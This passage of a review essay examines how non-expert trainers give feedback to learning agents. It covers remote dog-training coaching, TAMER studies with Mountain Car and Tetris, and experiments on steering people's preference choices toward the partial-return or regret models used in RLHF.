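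Of the 31 teams, 27 finished the online course and 24 attended a practical seminar. Twelve took the final field test, which required a dog to find at least half of the hidden samples, and eleven passed. Most who dropped out gave personal reasons, such as moving house.

In most of the 203 filmed exercises, the dog had to stare at a sample for five seconds without touching it. Teams met the goal in 179 exercises. In 23 of the 24 failures, the stare was too short, because the handler rewarded it early or the dog broke off. A handler who rewards a three-second stare when the criterion is five seconds is teaching the dog to stare for three. Grimm-Seyfarth and colleagues did not report how many of the failures were the handler's fault.

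Success online was a poor predictor of later results. The volunteers trained in two successive groups that did about equally well on video, but at the seminar, dogs in the first group found 76% of the samples they passed and dogs in the second found 36%. Online results also didn't predict which teams would take the field test, but owners who wanted to contribute to science or help their community were more likely to take it.

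Almost all the participants wanted more in-person training. The study had no group that learned entirely in person, so it can't show whether that would have worked better. It does show that owners can complete a long course of remote coaching, but that a good performance in front of their own camera is weak evidence that they and their dogs are ready to work elsewhere.

### Who counts as lay

In Knox and Stone's Mountain Car study, the best trainers did much better than the worst, but knowing who had a computer science background would have been little help in telling them apart. The four trainers without that background did no worse than the others.

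The gap between the best and worst trainers is probably smaller than it looks. Knox and Stone chose the best five and worst five by their results over all three training runs, then compared the groups on two of the same runs. Even if all 19 trainers had been equally skilled, luck would have ranked some above others. Ranking them by the practice run alone and comparing them on the other two would have been a fairer test of whether some trainers are consistently better.

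The trainer's own skill at the task also seems to matter little, at least in a simple game, because the bowling agents that Warnell and colleagues studied came to play at least as well as their trainers. Experience with animals does affect feedback. In Loftin and colleagues' study, the more experienced dog trainers tended to give no feedback on wrong moves, which works for an agent that can interpret silence but gives other agents less to learn from.

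"Lay" therefore describes what a trainer hasn't studied, which is a poor guide to how well they will train. A designer looking for good trainers would probably learn more from a short trial than from asking about qualifications. The Mountain Car and bowling trainers had also practised before their results counted, so a complete beginner's first agent might perform worse than the published ones.

### What the screen shows

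A trainer's feedback also depends on what the software displays. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game so far, and a third saw the game with a bar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

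The software measured uncertainty by comparing the current board with boards that had already received feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current board to the three most similar of those boards, nearest first, measured by features such as the height of each column. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the uncertainty is 16. Once the trainer presses a key, the current board counts as one that has received feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20 and the uncertainty falls to 6. It falls by the same amount whether or not the trainer judged the move correctly.

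| Display | Trainers | Training time | Key presses | Lines per game, final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 3.2 times as long | 2.7 times as many | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 2.3 times as long | 4.9 times as many | 645.1 |

Both displays kept people training for longer and led them to give more feedback. Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback. Their agents cleared the fewest lines, but the differences in lines cleared could easily be chance (p = 0.27 for the performance display and 0.24 for the uncertainty display). Nearly five times as much feedback therefore brought no detectable improvement.

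Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". In their view, trainers who could see an uncertainty bar tried to shrink it, and any key press would do that. The records offer some support for this. Trainers with the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a hump in the middle, which Li and colleagues thought were of little use for learning. Trainers in the same group who concentrated their feedback had better agents. Li, Whiteson and colleagues later simulated a trainer who gave poor feedback just to lower the bar, and the agent did not improve (*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, 2015). The simulation shows that distraction by the bar could explain the result, but not that the real trainers were distracted.

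Peng and colleagues' virtual dog also showed its uncertainty by slowing down, and it learned in fewer steps. The slower pace gave trainers more time to judge each move, and they had no score to try to improve. It may therefore be safer to show uncertainty through the agent's behaviour than as a number, though nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

### Teaching people to fit the algorithm

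The algorithm can also misinterpret careful feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by changing how people choose between two clips.

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gets 50 points for reaching its destination, ten moves away. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Most reward models are built on the assumption that people compare these totals, known as *partial returns*, and so prefer A.

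People might instead compare the clips by *regret*, which is how many points the van's choices lose compared with the best possible route. From the start, the best route earns 50 − 10, or 40 points. After clip B the van can still finish with 40, so its regret is zero. After clip A it is 13 moves away and can finish with at most −1 + 37, or 36, so its regret is 4. If the Bradley–Terry formula is applied directly to the differences in points, 88% of people who compare totals will choose A, and 98% of people who compare regret will choose B. An algorithm that assumes people compare totals would treat those choices of B as evidence that coins are bad or that some squares on the route are valuable in themselves.

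Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules and points of a game like this one, then tried three ways to steer their choices. They displayed each clip's total or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to compare totals, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to compare regret.

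| Method | Intended basis for choices | People in the steered group | Did choices fit it better? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Total | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the calculation | Total | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Teaching the calculation | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | Total | 10 | Yes | Yes |
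| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Total | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

The display had a strong effect even though nobody told people to use it. But it needs the true reward, which in practice is what the designer is trying to learn. Teaching and rewording don't have this problem. The results in the last column are less certain than those in the column before it, because the researchers judged them from graphs without a statistical test.

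Closer agreement with the algorithm's assumption did not always lead to a better learned reward. People trained to compare totals did so more consistently, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to totals, which can leave it unclear which reward a person has in mind. They overlook this case when they conclude that all the training improved the learned reward.

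Regret training did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules, and those people reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret assumption better than trained people's choices fitted the assumption about totals.

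Rewording a question is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck. The question instead moved people's choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. With ten people in each group and several comparisons, this could be a chance result, but it is still a reason to test a question before using it on a crowd.

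### Changing the person or the program

Coaching takes time for every new trainer. Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues estimate that their final stage took up to an hour for each owner, and Will (2025) points out in *Evaluating a Video Modeling Approach to Teach Shelter Volunteers* that shelters often lack the money to train volunteers properly. An hour might be worthwhile for a contractor who will rate answers for months. It would make no sense for the volunteers in Torne and colleagues' robot study, whose suggested share of the work took less than two minutes. A change to the program has to be made only once, although it can require ongoing computation. An algorithm based on regret, for example, usually has to re-estimate the best possible future from each state whenever its estimate of the reward changes.

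For some errors, it is clearly better to start by changing the program than by training people. Software can shift late feedback back to the right moment, but practice cannot eliminate a person's reaction time. If untrained people already judge roughly by regret, it is also easier to build that assumption into the algorithm than to teach everybody to add up points.

Software can't correct other errors, because it can't recover a judgement the trainer never made or tell a criterion set too high from a learner that is doing badly. Feedback on the trainer's behaviour can help, as it did for the shelter volunteers. Agnew's students also kept closer to their assigned reward rate when they received feedback on it. A program can count rewards and measure delays automatically, so it could coach a large crowd this way at little cost. Its designers would have to choose the measure carefully, because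 Li and colleagues' trainers might have done better if they hadn't been given a bar to shrink.

The two remedies can also interfere with each other. An agent that interprets silence learns faster from people who ignore wrong moves. If they are told to respond to every move, silence no longer carries information, and the agent loses that advantage. This follows from Loftin and colleagues' model, but they did not test it. More generally, a program fitted to untrained people may need adjusting once they have been trained.

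The effects of coaching lasted at least a month among the shelter volunteers and five weeks among the dog owners, but they did not always transfer to a new task. A program setting doesn't fade, but it can become unsuitable when the trainers or the task change. No experiment seems to have tested the two remedies separately on the same group of people and compared the gains.

Another risk is that instruction may change what people say they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change only how people expressed their wishes, and they could check the result because they had assigned the points themselves. With a chatbot, nobody knows the true reward. Asking raters which answer has the better immediate outcome might lead them to pick the more flattering one, and the reward model would record that as their preference. People also change their answers without instruction. Hatgis-Kessell and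 colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should follow.

The danger is smaller when the lesson concerns timing. When a coach tells an owner to reward a sit sooner, the owner still decides what the dog should do, and both can see whether the dog does it. Teaching raters which answers are good affects the goal itself, so their choices can't serve as an independent check on the lesson. Designers could leave some raters uninstructed and compare their choices with those of the instructed raters. A difference would show that the instructions had an effect, but the designers would still have to find out which group's choices were closer to what people wanted.
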